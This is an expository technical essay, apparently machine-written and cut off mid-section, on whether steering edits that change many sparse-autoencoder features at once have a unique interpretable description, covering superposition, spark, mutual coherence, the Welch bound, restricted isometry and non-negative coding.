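# Whether interventions that change many dictionary features at once still have an interpretable meaning

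## Feature dictionaries, steering, and what it means to describe an intervention by features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a vector of d numbers, called the activation, that later layers compute from. Researchers who try to work out what activations represent often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), one of the main tools of interpretability research. An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large, fixed set called the dictionary. Researchers can often label these directions with concepts, such as anger or weddings, by looking at the texts on which they are active.

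The same directions can also describe interventions. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector to them, to change what the model writes. An SAE lets researchers describe such a vector by the features it raises and lowers. If the edit is along a single direction, the description is short and fairly easy to test. But many steering vectors are mixtures of hundreds of features, and because the directions in a dictionary overlap, quite different lists of features can add up to the same vector. It is then unclear how much a reader can learn about the edit from such a long list.

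### Superposition

A single entry of an activation seldom has a clear meaning on its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave what is now the standard explanation. In its account, a network represents each feature (roughly, a property of the input) as a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's value. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the use of nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions.

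Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference between them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72° apart. If two neighbouring features are present, each with value 1, projecting the activation onto the first direction returns 1 + cos 72° = 1.31, and the extra 0.31 comes from the second feature.

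Whether a network stores more features than it has dimensions depends on how rarely the features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, on perpendicular axes. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. These arrangements work because few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues note that when too many are present, a single activation can be reconstructed in several ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an extreme case in which three directions in a plane, at 120° to one another, sum to zero, so an activation with all three features equally present is identical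 to an activation with none.

### The sparse autoencoder

In a toy model the feature directions are there to inspect. In a trained language model researchers have to estimate them, and an SAE does so by learning to rebuild activations. Write h for an activation. The SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix E, adds a bias b and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives the code z, a list of m coefficients of which only k are non-zero. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary D, a matrix with d rows and m columns, and adds a second bias c to produce the reconstruction ĥ. Each column D_i is one feature direction, of length 1. Because m is larger than d, the dictionary is overcomplete. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ while either penalising or capping the number of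 non-zero coefficients. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE sets every coefficient below a learned threshold to zero. Neither kind produces negative coefficients, which makes it harder to describe a difference between two activations, where a feature's coefficient may decrease.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with between about 16,000 and one million feature directions, trained with a target of 10 to 150 active directions per activation. The paper uses "latents" for the learned directions and "features" for the concepts that the model itself is supposed to represent. Most other papers use "feature" for both, but a feature-level description of an edit always describes it in terms of learned directions, whatever the model's own concepts may be.

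Notation also varies between papers, and some swap the meanings of d and m. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) uses D for the length of an activation and h for the code.

| Quantity | Letter | McDougall and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Morise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | h | x | h | x |
| Length of an activation | d | n | m | D |
| Number of feature directions | m | M | d | H |
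| Matrix of feature directions | D | W_dec | W | W_dec |
| Code | z | f(x) | f | h |

### Four ways to intervene

The oldest of the common methods needs no dictionary. A researcher collects pairs of prompts, one showing the desired behaviour and one showing its opposite or its absence, records the activations on both and averages the differences:

v = average of (h on the positive prompt − h on the negative prompt)

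During generation, the model runs on h + αv, where α sets the strength. The contrastive steering vector v is a list of d numbers, constructed without using features.

A second method adds one column of the dictionary, so that h becomes h + αD_i. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents this as a common form of feature steering. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. A variant, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes from earlier work at Anthropic, clamps the feature's coefficient z_i to a chosen value α. Clamping adds (α − z_i)D_i, so the size of the edit differs from token to token. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda compared the first two methods on GPT-2 XL, using the difference between the activations on "Anger" and on "Calm" as the contrastive vector. The most active feature on "Anger" was recognisably an anger feature, though it made up only 16% of the summed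 coefficients. Adding that one direction gave a better trade-off between angry vocabulary and damage to the model than adding the whole vector did.

Researchers can also change several coefficients at once by adding v = DΔz, where Δz lists the changes. In the smallest case, which involves two features, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) replaced one first name with another by switching off the original name's feature and adding the new name's. Morise builds longer lists one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that most reduces the gap between the steered model's pattern of active features and that of a target set of texts. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, rank features by how strongly they separate positive from negative examples and sum the top-ranked features, weighted by mean activation.

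The fourth method passes the activation through the SAE, edits the code, and hands the model the decoder's output in place of h. This looks equivalent to adding DΔz and is not, because the SAE never rebuilds h perfectly. If e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, the model receives

D(z + Δz) + c = h + DΔz − e

and the term −e appears nowhere in the list of feature changes. It can matter. In Conmy and Nanda's set-up, inserting the unedited reconstruction already raised the model's prediction loss from 2.88 to 3.06. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, avoid the problem by subtracting the contributions of the features they want to remove from the original h, which leaves the error in place. Top-k SAEs bring a further complication, which Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*,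 gives as a reason for adding a vector instead: if a feature falls outside the k largest, amplifying it has no effect on the reconstruction.

Three of the four methods thus start from a feature list and compute the vector from it. The contrastive vector has no such list, so one has to find a Δz with DΔz = v, at least approximately. One can feed v to the encoder, encode the positive and negative activations separately and subtract the codes, or drop the encoder and search for a short combination of dictionary columns that approximates v. These procedures can give different feature lists for the same v and D. Lewis Smith, in a companion note to Conmy and Nanda's, recommends treating learning a dictionary and computing coefficients in it as separate problems.

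The difficulty remains when a researcher starts from a list of features, because the model receives only the sum of their columns. If the researcher adds up 500 columns, any other combination of columns with the same total describes what the model received just as exactly. The original list is special only as a record of how the researcher built the vector.

### Dense interventions

An intervention is dense when its feature-level description changes many features at once, up to or beyond the number at which theorems on sparse representation stop guaranteeing that the description is unique. That number depends on how much the directions in D overlap. Papers also use "dense" for the steering vector itself. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), for example, contrasts a direction built from a few selected features with a "dense difference-in-means vector", which is built from raw activations. Here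 the term describes Δz, because any steering vector, even a single column of D, has mostly non-zero entries in the model's own d coordinates.

The size of an edit is naturally compared with the number of features active in an ordinary activation. That number was about 60 of 131,072 in Conmy and Nanda's SAE and 256 of 65,536 in the one Morise trained for Llama 3.1 8B, which is high. Edits often involve many more features; Liu and colleagues tested sums of 100 to 1,500. Yap trained linear probes on SAE codes to predict five traits of an AI agent, such as autonomy and eagerness to use tools, and multiplied the probe weights by the dictionary to get steering vectors. Accounting for 95% of a vector's squared length took between 315 and 595 features, depending on the trait, while the SAEs themselves allowed 64 or 96 active features per token. These counts are approximate because squared length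 can be divided exactly among features only when their directions are perpendicular. Yap calls the vectors extremely sparse, which is true relative to a dictionary of 16,384 features, but they use five to nine times as many features as the SAE uses to describe an ordinary activation.

Contrastive vectors tend to be dense because they average over many pairs of prompts. If each activation has 60 active features, one pair can change at most 120 coefficients, but the average over several hundred pairs includes the changes from all of them. An unconstrained decomposition is denser still. If the columns of D span the space, any d linearly independent columns are enough to write v exactly, and for almost any v all d coefficients will be non-zero, which means 2,048 in Yap's model. The least-squares solution with the smallest coefficients typically spreads v over nearly all m columns.

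Steering can work with only a few features, though. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that two features were enough to rebuild a working refusal direction in the small model Phi-3 Mini, but that no short combination was found with the same approach to reproduce sycophancy steering in Gemma models. How many features an edit needs seems to vary with the behaviour, the model and the dictionary.

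### Three questions about one edit

Saying that a dense edit has an interpretable meaning can amount to three different claims, which an example from *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) helps to separate. The paper builds a contrastive vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts on Gemma 2 2B. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the uncorrigible answers and not on the corrigible ones, so the vector points away from its direction. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either. But the two features' directions are nearly opposite (cosine −0.82), and the SAE's encoder cannot return negative numbers, so when the vector goes through the SAE, 3517 is raised and 14004 is at zero. The edit can therefore be described as lowering 14004 or as raising 3517. Mayne and colleagues find the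 first description more natural.

Without some restriction on Δz, the description of an edit by features is never unique. D has more columns than rows, so there are at least m − d independent ways to change the code without changing DΔz. For Morise's dictionary, m − d is 61,440. Preferring descriptions with fewer features can sometimes single one out. For example, suppose an edit is exactly −1 along feature 14004. The nearest multiple of feature 3517 is +0.82, which misses the target by a vector of length 0.57 that other features would have to supply. The description using feature 14004 is clearly preferable because it needs one coefficient instead of several. But when a description already contains 500 features, a few more or fewer barely change its length, so the preference for short descriptions is much less useful for choosing between them.

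Even a unique description can be unstable under small errors. Steering vectors are averages over a limited sample and SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, so v is known only approximately. If features 14004 and 3517 were the only ones allowed, their coefficients would be unique, but their directions largely cancel, so the sum of the two directions has length 0.6. An error of length 0.06 in v can therefore shift both coefficients by 0.1. The same shift would take an error of 0.14 for a perpendicular pair, but only about 0.014 for a pair with a cosine of −0.99.

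The remaining question is whether the description predicts the effect on the model. Steering with v cannot distinguish the two readings, because the model receives the same vector under both. Their predictions differ only for other edits. If the vector works by lowering 14004, subtracting that direction alone should make the answers more corrigible, and restoring it after steering should undo much of the change. If it works by raising 3517, adding that direction alone should have the same effect, and removing it after steering should undo much of the change. This test is limited because adding 3517 also writes −0.82 along 14004. When an edit changes many features, prediction also requires knowing how their effects combine. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) worked with one feature at a time and left that as an open problem. Ma and colleagues point out that a linear decoder does not make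 the effects combine linearly, since the later layers are non-linear and can make features reinforce or suppress one another. Strong steering can also push activations off-distribution, where effects measured at ordinary strengths may no longer hold.

Good answers to the first two questions do not guarantee a good answer to the third. Two of Yap's probes used the same SAE at the same layer and predicted their traits about equally well, with R² of 0.795 for risk calibration and 0.792 for eagerness to use tools. The tool-use vector made the agent call more tools, but the risk vector, at every strength tried, only made it ask the user less often, without getting it to do anything else instead.

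## When a sum of feature directions has only one sparse description

Long before SAEs existed, signal-processing researchers wanted to write signals as sums of a few spikes and a few sinusoids. A dictionary that contains both is overcomplete, so the same signal can have several descriptions. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews the theory that grew out of this problem. For steering, the question is how many features an edit v can involve before a second list, just as short, could add up to the same v.

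The least-squares solution of DΔz = v is always unique but rarely sparse. Minimising the number of non-zero coefficients instead gives a sparse solution if one exists, but several solutions may tie, and finding even one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every D and v.

### Spark

The spark of D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with non-zero coefficients sums to zero. The pentagon of five directions in a plane has spark 3, because any two of its directions are independent and any three are dependent. The spark of a dictionary is at most d + 1, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent.

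If Δz has k non-zero coefficients and k < spark(D)/2, then no other list of k or fewer features gives the same edit. To prove this, suppose that Δz and Δz′ both give v and that each has at most k non-zero coefficients. Then D(Δz − Δz′) = 0, and Δz − Δz′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If Δz and Δz′ differed, some set of at most 2k columns of D would be linearly dependent. No such set exists because 2k is smaller than the spark, so Δz = Δz′.

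The same subtraction shows that two different lists for the same edit must have at least spark(D) features in total. If the spark is 32 and one list has 10 features, every other list has at least 22.

Tropp's *Greed is Good* (2004) gives the full result, crediting it to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen. The condition k < spark(D)/2 is also necessary for every combination of k features to have a unique description. The features in a smallest dependent set have a weighted sum of zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of that equation gives two descriptions of the same vector, each using about spark(D)/2 features. In the pentagon, with the directions numbered around the circle, the first two add up to −1.62 times the fourth, so raising features 1 and 2 by 1 each is the same edit as lowering feature 4 by 1.62.

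Spark is hard to compute because it depends on every subset of columns. A dictionary of 4,096 directions has about 3.6 × 10²⁹ subsets of size ten alone. Researchers therefore bound the spark from below using quantities that are easier to compute.

### Mutual coherence and the Welch bound

The simplest of these is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two different columns. Computing μ for 4,096 directions takes about 8.4 million comparisons.

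A short argument connects μ to the spark. Suppose p columns are dependent, so that c₁D₁ + … + c_pD_p = 0, and number them so that c₁ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the dot product with D₁ gives

c₁ = −(c₂ D₁·D₂ + … + c_p D₁·D_p)

Each of the p − 1 terms on the right is at most μ|c₁| in absolute value, so |c₁| ≤ (p − 1)μ|c₁| and p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a description with k features is unique whenever

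k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Both Tropp and Bruckstein et al. derive the same bound from Gershgorin's disc theorem, a general result about matrix eigenvalues. The bound is exact for some dictionaries. For example, three directions in a plane at 120° to one another have μ = 1/2, so the bound gives a spark of at least 3, and their spark is exactly 3.

Under the same inequality, two practical methods are guaranteed to find the unique list. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the feature whose direction has the largest absolute dot product with v, refits the coefficients of all features chosen so far, subtracts their weighted sum from v and repeats with the remainder. If the largest coefficient in the true list has absolute value a, that feature's absolute dot product with v is at least a(1 − (k − 1)μ), while that of a feature outside the list is at most akμ. The first bound is larger exactly when k < ½(1 +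 1/μ), so the method picks a feature from the true list first, and the same argument applies at each later step. Basis pursuit instead solves a linear programme that minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients subject to DΔz = v.

How small μ can be depends on d and m. Write G = DᵀD for the m × m table of dot products between directions. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues sum to m. At most d of them are non-zero, so their squares sum to at least m²/d. The sum of squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of squared entries of G, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Combining the two gives the Welch bound:

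μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For d = 768 and m = 4,096, the lower bound on coherence is about 0.033. Even if every pair of directions overlapped as little as this bound allows, coherence would guarantee uniqueness for at most 15 features. For d = 2,304 and m = 16,384, the bound is about 0.019 and the guarantee covers at most 26 features. SAEs often use more features than this for an ordinary activation; k = 40 is well within the range that McDougall and colleagues used.

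The table shows the same calculation for three SAEs whose sizes and settings are known. The values in the fourth and fifth columns are for an ideal dictionary of the same size as each SAE.

| SAE | d | m | Smallest possible μ | Largest k with guaranteed uniqueness | k in the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yap | 2,048 | 16,384 | 0.021 | 24 | 64 or 96 |
| *Superposition Without Interference?* | 2,304 | 65,536 | 0.020 | 24 | 20 |
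| Morise | 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.015 | 33 | 256 |

Making the dictionary smaller would not help much. When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d, so the guarantee stops at about √d/2 features however many directions there are. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion about how the guarantee grows with d in *DB-KSVD*, which adapts a classical dictionary-learning algorithm to language models. Guaranteeing uniqueness for a list of 40 features takes about 6,200 dimensions, and a list of 500 takes about a million. Higher-order versions of the Welch bound, which *Superposition Without Interference?* also gives, can only lower the number of features the guarantee covers, and they have no effect until m exceeds d(d + 1)/2, which is 295,296 for d = 768.

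Trained dictionaries are not ideal, and the guarantee depends on the pair of features with the largest absolute cosine. If that value is 1/3 or more, the guarantee covers only one feature. In the corrigibility example, features 14004 and 3517 are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.82, so this limit applies to the whole dictionary, including edits that involve neither of them.

Tropp addresses this weakness with the cumulative coherence, or Babel function, μ₁(s), which is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one direction and s others. If μ₁(p − 1) < 1, any p columns are independent, by the same argument as before. Suppose one pair in a dictionary has cosine −0.82 and every other pair has a cosine within ±0.02. Then μ₁(9) ≤ 0.82 + 8 × 0.02 = 0.98, so any ten columns are independent and the spark is at least 11. Every list of up to five features is therefore unique, whereas coherence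 alone guarantees this only for single features. The improvement is much larger in an infinite dictionary that Tropp constructs, where each direction has a cosine of 1/5 with its neighbours, 1/25 with the next ones along, and so on. Coherence guarantees recovery of only two features at a time in this dictionary, but μ₁(s) stays below 1/2 for every s, which guarantees recovery of any finite combination. An SAE dictionary gains less from this if each direction overlaps slightly with thousands of others, because the small overlaps add up.

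### Restricted isometry and the effect of error

Coherence looks at pairs of columns. The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at larger sets directly. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define δ_s as the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_s)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖c‖²

holds for every code c with at most s non-zero entries, where ‖c‖ is the length of c. A dictionary with small δ_s nearly preserves the lengths of all such codes. Only the lower half matters for uniqueness, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it separately: for some γ > 0, ‖Dc‖ ≥ γ‖c‖ for every c with at most 2k non-zero entries. If two lists of at most k features give the same v, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, so

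‖Δz − Δz′‖ ≤ (1/γ)‖D(Δz − Δz′)‖ = 0

and the lists are identical.

For exact sums this is the spark condition in another form, because a positive γ exists exactly when every 2k columns are independent. What it adds is the size of γ, which determines how much an error in v matters. Suppose two lists of at most k features each reproduce v to within ε. Their sums are then at most 2ε apart, so the lists themselves are at most 2ε/γ apart. Coherence gives a value for γ, since γ² is at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ, and the result is

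‖Δz − Δz′‖² ≤ 4ε² / (1 − (2k − 1)μ)

Bruckstein and colleagues present this stability theorem in their review. It comes from a line of work that includes *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006). In the ideal dictionary with d = 768 and m = 4,096, two lists of 10 features can differ by at most 3.2ε. The limit rises to 8.4ε at 15 features, the most for which coherence guarantees uniqueness. If v is known to within 5% of its length, two 15-feature lists could therefore differ by up to 42% of that length.

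RIP can hold at much larger k than coherence can guarantee, at least for random directions. There are roughly (em/2k)^(2k) sets of 2k columns, where e is the base of natural logarithms, and the chance that a random set distorts lengths too much falls exponentially with d. For the total chance of failure to be small, d has to be larger than the logarithm of the number of sets, up to a constant, which gives the condition

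d ≳ k log(m/k)

Here the required d grows almost in proportion to k, whereas the coherence bound requires d to grow with k². For k = 40, k log(m/k) is about 185 when m = 4,096 and d = 768, and about 241 when m = 16,384 and d = 2,304, so it is well below d in both cases. For k = 500 and m = 16,384, it is about 1,750, which is close enough to 2,304 that the answer depends on the constant factor in the bound. That constant depends on how much distortion one accepts.

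This does not settle the matter for a trained dictionary, because its directions are not random. Verifying RIP means bounding the distortion for every set of 2k columns, and for k = 40 and m = 4,096 there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets. No efficient general method is known. Finding a violation is easier because one bad set is enough. The pair with cosine −0.82 makes δ_s at least 0.82 for every s ≥ 2, because the two directions largely cancel when added. The sparsest list can still be unique, since uniqueness only needs δ_2k < 1. But the condition that the review by Bruckstein and colleagues gives as sufficient for basis pursuit to find that list is δ_2k ≤ 0.41, and this dictionary fails it for every k.

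All these guarantees assume a given dictionary, but two SAEs trained on the same layer can have different dictionaries. Peng and colleagues prove a result that also covers this case. Suppose a dictionary with a positive γ describes every activation exactly using at most K features, and all combinations of K features occur with sufficiently varied coefficients. Then no other dictionary with a positive γ can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K features, and any smaller one must use at least 2K features for some activations. The theorem assumes exact reconstruction, which no trained SAE achieves.

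### Worst cases and typical cases

An edit with more features than a bound covers may still have a unique description. Coherence gives only a lower limit on the spark, and the spark condition covers even the worst-case choice of features and coefficients. Bruckstein and colleagues compared these limits on a random dictionary of 200 directions in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees uniqueness for only one feature. Its spark was 101, so every description with up to 50 features is in fact unique. They then drew random sparse codes, 100 for each number of features, and tried to recover them from their sums. Both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit succeeded with up to 26 features. When they added an error a tenth as long as the sum, recovery remained good up to about 15 features.

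RIP-based guarantees can fall just as far short of what works in practice. For random dictionaries with twice as many directions as dimensions, Candes and Tao proved that basis pursuit works if the features in use make up no more than 0.023% of the dictionary. In their experiments, it worked up to about 17%. With 4,096 directions in 2,048 dimensions, the proven limit is less than one feature and the experimental limit is almost 700. The gap exists partly because the proof's constants are loose, as Candes and Tao note, and partly because the proof covers every possible combination of features, while the experiments sampled random ones.

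Tropp gives a test that can improve on these general conditions for a particular list of features. For each feature outside the list, the test finds the combination of listed directions closest to that feature's direction and adds up the absolute coefficients. If the total is below 1 for every outside feature, both recovery methods return the list, whatever coefficients the listed features have, and every other exact description has a larger sum of absolute coefficients. A researcher can run this test on a real dictionary, since it takes only one least-squares fit per outside feature. But it does not work for very long lists either, because for k listed features with random directions the total is about 0.8k/√d, which passes 1 at around 35 features when d = 768.

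Exact uniqueness, however, extends to almost every sum of fewer than d features if the feature directions are in general position, meaning that every set of d directions is linearly independent. Random directions have this property with probability 1. Let S be a set of fewer than d features whose coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and let T be another set of fewer than d features that omits at least one member of S. The sums that both S and T can produce form a subspace of the span of S. This subspace is smaller than the full span, because otherwise the omitted member would be a combination of the directions in T, and at most d directions would be dependent. It therefore has zero volume within the span of S. Since there are only finitely many sets T, the random sum avoids all of these subspaces with probability 1. If T contains all of S, its directions are still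 independent, so the extra features get coefficients of zero.

When a researcher builds an edit by adding 500 dictionary columns in a 2,304-dimensional layer, those 500 columns are therefore almost certainly its sparsest description. Any other exact description would need at least 2,304 features. This is a much stronger reason to prefer the original list than the coherence bound could provide.

This uniqueness result does not carry over to contrastive vectors, which are not built from columns of D. Tropp uses the same volume argument to show that an arbitrary vector almost never equals a combination of fewer than d dictionary directions. A short feature list for a contrastive vector is therefore an approximation with some error ε, and other short lists may approximate the vector about as well. The same is true of the sum of 500 columns if someone sees only the vector and accepts a small error.

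Stability is then the practical limit, and it gets worse as lists grow. For random directions, γ on a typical set of 2k columns is about 1 − √(2k/d). With d = 768, this is 0.68 for lists of 40 features, 0.12 for lists of 300, and zero for lists of 384. Two lists of 300 features that each approximate v with an error of 1% of its length can therefore differ by about 17% of that length, even when the features overlap no more than random ones do. Unfavourable sets of columns allow larger differences.

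### Non-negative coefficients

SAE codes are never negative, which rules out some competing descriptions, such as replacing features 1 and 2 in the pentagon with −1.62 of feature 4. *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky, 2008) shows that if all the columns of D lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, a sufficiently sparse non-negative solution is the only non-negative solution, sparse or not. How sparse it must be depends on a form of coherence.

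The one-sidedness is what makes other solutions impossible. If w is a vector that has a positive dot product with every column, then taking the dot product of w with both sides of Dz = v gives

(w·D₁)z₁ + … + (w·D_m)z_m = w·v

The right-hand side is fixed, so all non-negative solutions have the same weighted sum of coefficients. If z is sparse enough that its weighted sum of absolute coefficients is strictly smaller than that of every other solution, no other non-negative solution can exist, because its weighted sum would have to equal that of z.

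*A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) points out that one-sidedness is also necessary. Without it, some non-negative combination of columns sums to zero, and adding that combination to a solution gives another. The pentagon fails because its five directions sum to zero. The sum of features 1 and 2 also equals 2.62 of feature 1 plus 1.62 of feature 3, which is still two features with positive coefficients. The same paper studies matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1, which are automatically one-sided, and finds that the number of features with guaranteed uniqueness can grow in proportion to the dimension. Feature directions in a language model have entries of both signs. If they were random, they would almost never all lie on one side once m is well above 2d, as it is in most SAEs. A linear programme can check the condition for a trained dictionary.

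Edits usually lower some features and raise others, so Δz has coefficients of both signs and the guarantee does not apply. Giving every feature two columns, D_i for raising it and −D_i for lowering it, allows all coefficients to be non-negative, but the guarantee still does not apply because no hyperplane through the origin has both D_i and −D_i strictly on the same side. Knowing some of the signs can still help. *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (2013) studies codes in which only some coefficients have to be non-negative, and reports that imposing this partial constraint improved recovery. Using this constraint for steering would require a reason to believe beforehand that an edit only raises certain features.

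Another option is to describe the activations before and after the edit instead of the edit itself. Both have non-negative codes, and if each code uses at most k features, each is unique whenever k < spark(D)/2. The difference between the codes can involve 2k features, so guaranteeing its uniqueness from v alone would require twice the spark. However, describing the two activations makes the result depend on the original activation as well as on v, so the same steering vector can have different feature lists at different tokens. This approach also works only while the steered activation still has a sparse code.

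## How ambiguous the description becomes when many features are changed

Many steering edits change more features than the coherence and RIP guarantees cover. Such an edit may have several short descriptions, and any two of them differ by a vector in the null space of D, the set of vectors n with Dn = 0. Adding any vector in the null space to one description gives another description of the same edit. The null space has at least m − d dimensions, which is 14,080 for d = 2,304 and m = 16,384.

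If every list of coefficients is allowed, v barely constrains any single coefficient. Whenever D_i is a linear combination of other columns, some null vector has a non-zero entry for feature i, and adding a multiple of it can give that feature's coefficient any value without changing v. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) notes that when variables outnumber observations in a regression, some variable always has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative one in another, and gives this as the main reason to distrust the coefficients.

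What v does settle is a set of weighted sums. For any direction u,

u·v = (u·D₁)Δz₁ + … + (u·D_m)Δz_m

and every description has to give the same total. At most d of these sums are independent, so v supplies 2,304 equations for 16,384 unknown coefficients.

Limiting edits to short lists of features can remove the ambiguity, but only up to a certain length. Because the spark is at most d + 1, no dictionary guarantees uniqueness for every combination of (d + 1)/2 or more features. For d = 2,304, the guarantee can cover at most 1,152 features. In three dimensions, uniqueness can fail with two features. Suppose four unit feature directions lie at 60° to a unit vector v, with features 1 and 2 on opposite sides of v in one plane and features 3 and 4 on opposite sides in the perpendicular plane. Within each pair, the components perpendicular to v cancel and the components along v are each cos 60°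 = 1/2, so the pair sums to v. Raising features 1 and 2 by one unit each is therefore the same edit as raising features 3 and 4 by one unit each.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this construction, with the angle left variable, to prove that two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations perfectly from almost perpendicular sets of feature directions. When the angle is 80° instead of 60°, each direction in one pair has a cosine of 0.03 with each direction in the other, and no direction has a cosine above 0.18 with v.

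### Three directions in a plane

The smallest useful example has unit directions at 0°, 60° and 120°. The middle one is the sum of the other two, D₂ = D₁ + D₃. Suppose their labels are "capital city", "Paris" and "France". The edit that adds D₂ then has the descriptions

(t, 1 − t, t) for every number t

At t = 0 the edit raises "Paris". At t = 1 it raises "capital city" and "France" and leaves "Paris" alone, and at t = 2 it lowers "Paris", although the model receives the same two numbers in all three cases.

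A researcher needs a rule to get a single answer. Basis pursuit minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, called the ℓ1 size. Here that sum is 1 + t for t between 0 and 1 and exceeds 1 outside that range, so it is smallest at t = 0. Another rule minimises the sum of squared coefficients, and therefore the ℓ2 size. That sum is 2t² + (1 − t)², which is smallest at t = 1/3. A third approach takes the dot product of v with each direction, without minimising anything.

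| Rule | Coefficients | Sum of the listed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Least ℓ1 | (0, 1, 0) | D₂ |
| Least ℓ2 | (1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | D₂ |
| Inner products | (1/2, 1, 1/2) | 1.5 D₂ |

Used as coefficients, the inner products give a sum of one and a half times v, so they do not describe the edit. The excess comes from interference. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that this can give even an absent feature a non-zero reading. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, warn against using such readings as coefficients. The inner products are still useful as readings, because they are unique and a small change in v changes them only slightly.

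Requiring non-negative coefficients does not remove the ambiguity. The three directions at 120° to one another sum to zero, so (a, b, c) describes the same edit as (a + 5, b + 5, c + 5). Only the differences between coefficients are fixed. From v alone, a reader can learn that the edit raises feature 1 by 2 more than feature 3, but not whether it raises either of them.

### What the rules do in a large dictionary

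The least-ℓ2 rule gives Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹v, which spreads an edit thinly over many features. If a researcher adds a single column D_i, the rule gives feature i the coefficient D_iᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D_i. These coefficients sum to d over all m features, so their average is d/m, or 0.14 for the dictionary above. The rule therefore typically describes an edit that raises one feature by 1 as 0.14 of that feature plus small amounts of thousands of others. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect when they applied the rule to a signal made from a single dictionary element.

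The ℓ1 rule gives much shorter lists, and ties are rare. Tibshirani reviews the theory for the lasso, a version of the rule that balances ℓ1 size against error, and shows that the solution is unique with probability 1 if the entries of the dictionary come from a continuous distribution. This result is standard, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) includes a form of it as an exercise.

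Even when the rule gives a unique answer, a small change in the dictionary can still change that answer completely. In the example with two pairs, both lists have ℓ1 size 2, so the rule does not give a unique answer. If features 3 and 4 move to 59° from v, they need coefficients of only 0.97 and the rule selects them. If they move to 61°, it selects features 1 and 2. Moving features 3 and 4 by two degrees therefore replaces every feature in the description. A unique lasso solution also has at most d non-zero coefficients, so if a researcher changes 3,000 features in a layer of 2,304 dimensions, the rule cannot return the original list.

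An SAE's encoder is a selection rule too. Suppose that in the plane it computes inner products and sets those below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.6 it returns (0, 1, 0), and with a threshold of 0.4 it returns (1/2, 1, 1/2). The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* treats each type of encoder as solving its own constrained optimisation problem, and says the encoder works well only if the data have the matching geometry. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an encoder produces a code in one pass, but less precisely than a separate search for each input. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the dictionary and replaces the encoder with a stronger sparse-approximation algorithm. This can change the features reported for an activation while the activation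 and D stay the same.

### The range of one coefficient

Instead of choosing one description, a researcher can ask how much the acceptable ones disagree. Fix an error ε and a size budget B. The attribution range of feature i is the interval from the smallest to the largest value of Δz_i over all lists with

‖DΔz − v‖ ≤ ε and ‖Δz‖₁ ≤ B

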